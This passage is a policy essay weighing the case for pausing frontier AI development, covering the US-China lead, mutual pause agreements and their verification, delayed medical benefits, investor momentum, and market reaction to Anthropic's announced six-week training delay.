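A pause by American companies could let China catch up. Amodei estimates the American lead at 6 to 12 months, so a full six-week halt in progress would use up about 12 to 23 percent of it. If the AI Futures Project is right that Anthropic's narrower delay sets progress back only two to three days, it uses up less than 2 percent. A delay that small also looks ineffective, though, and a pause long enough to matter for safety would give up much more of the lead.

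Supporters reply that countries could pause together instead of racing or stopping alone. Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* describes a pause that would slow the training of new models in both the United States and China while people continued to use existing ones. It concedes that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat. These are serious objections to a particular agreement, but not to the idea of a mutual pause. The two countries have made at least a small start with a new hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

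Enforcement may be the hardest part of any such agreement. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. It also doubts that research on verification would solve the main problem. After trying to create a neutral international body to identify the sources of cyberattacks, it concluded that persuading rival countries to commit to such an institution was harder than knowing what the institution should do.

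A pause limited to the largest training runs would need less surveillance than a general ban, because few organizations can afford such runs. Anthropic has pointed to nuclear arms control as a loose model, according to Scientific American. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) also thinks a unilateral slowdown doesn't work, but describes verification methods that one or both countries could use. These proposals don't resolve the Internet Governance Project's point about commitment, because both governments would still have to accept inspections that might expose valuable secrets.

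A pause could also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Delaying that research could lead to more deaths from disease, even if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that the loss could be permanent. Investment drives much of AI's rapid progress, the argument goes, and investors are easily frightened. A pause could destroy that momentum and leave only the slower improvement of computer chips. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than taking even a moderate existential risk.

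KatjaGrace (2026) had taken the opposite view about three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me*, arguing that the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. KatjaGrace also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. The argument about restarting is persuasive against the fear of a permanent stop, but less so against the fear that a restart would take ten years because investors and skilled staff had moved on.

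The fear that a short, limited pause would make investment collapse looks exaggerated. Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced a six-week training delay. The stock was newly listed and volatile, so one day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as the start of an AI winter.
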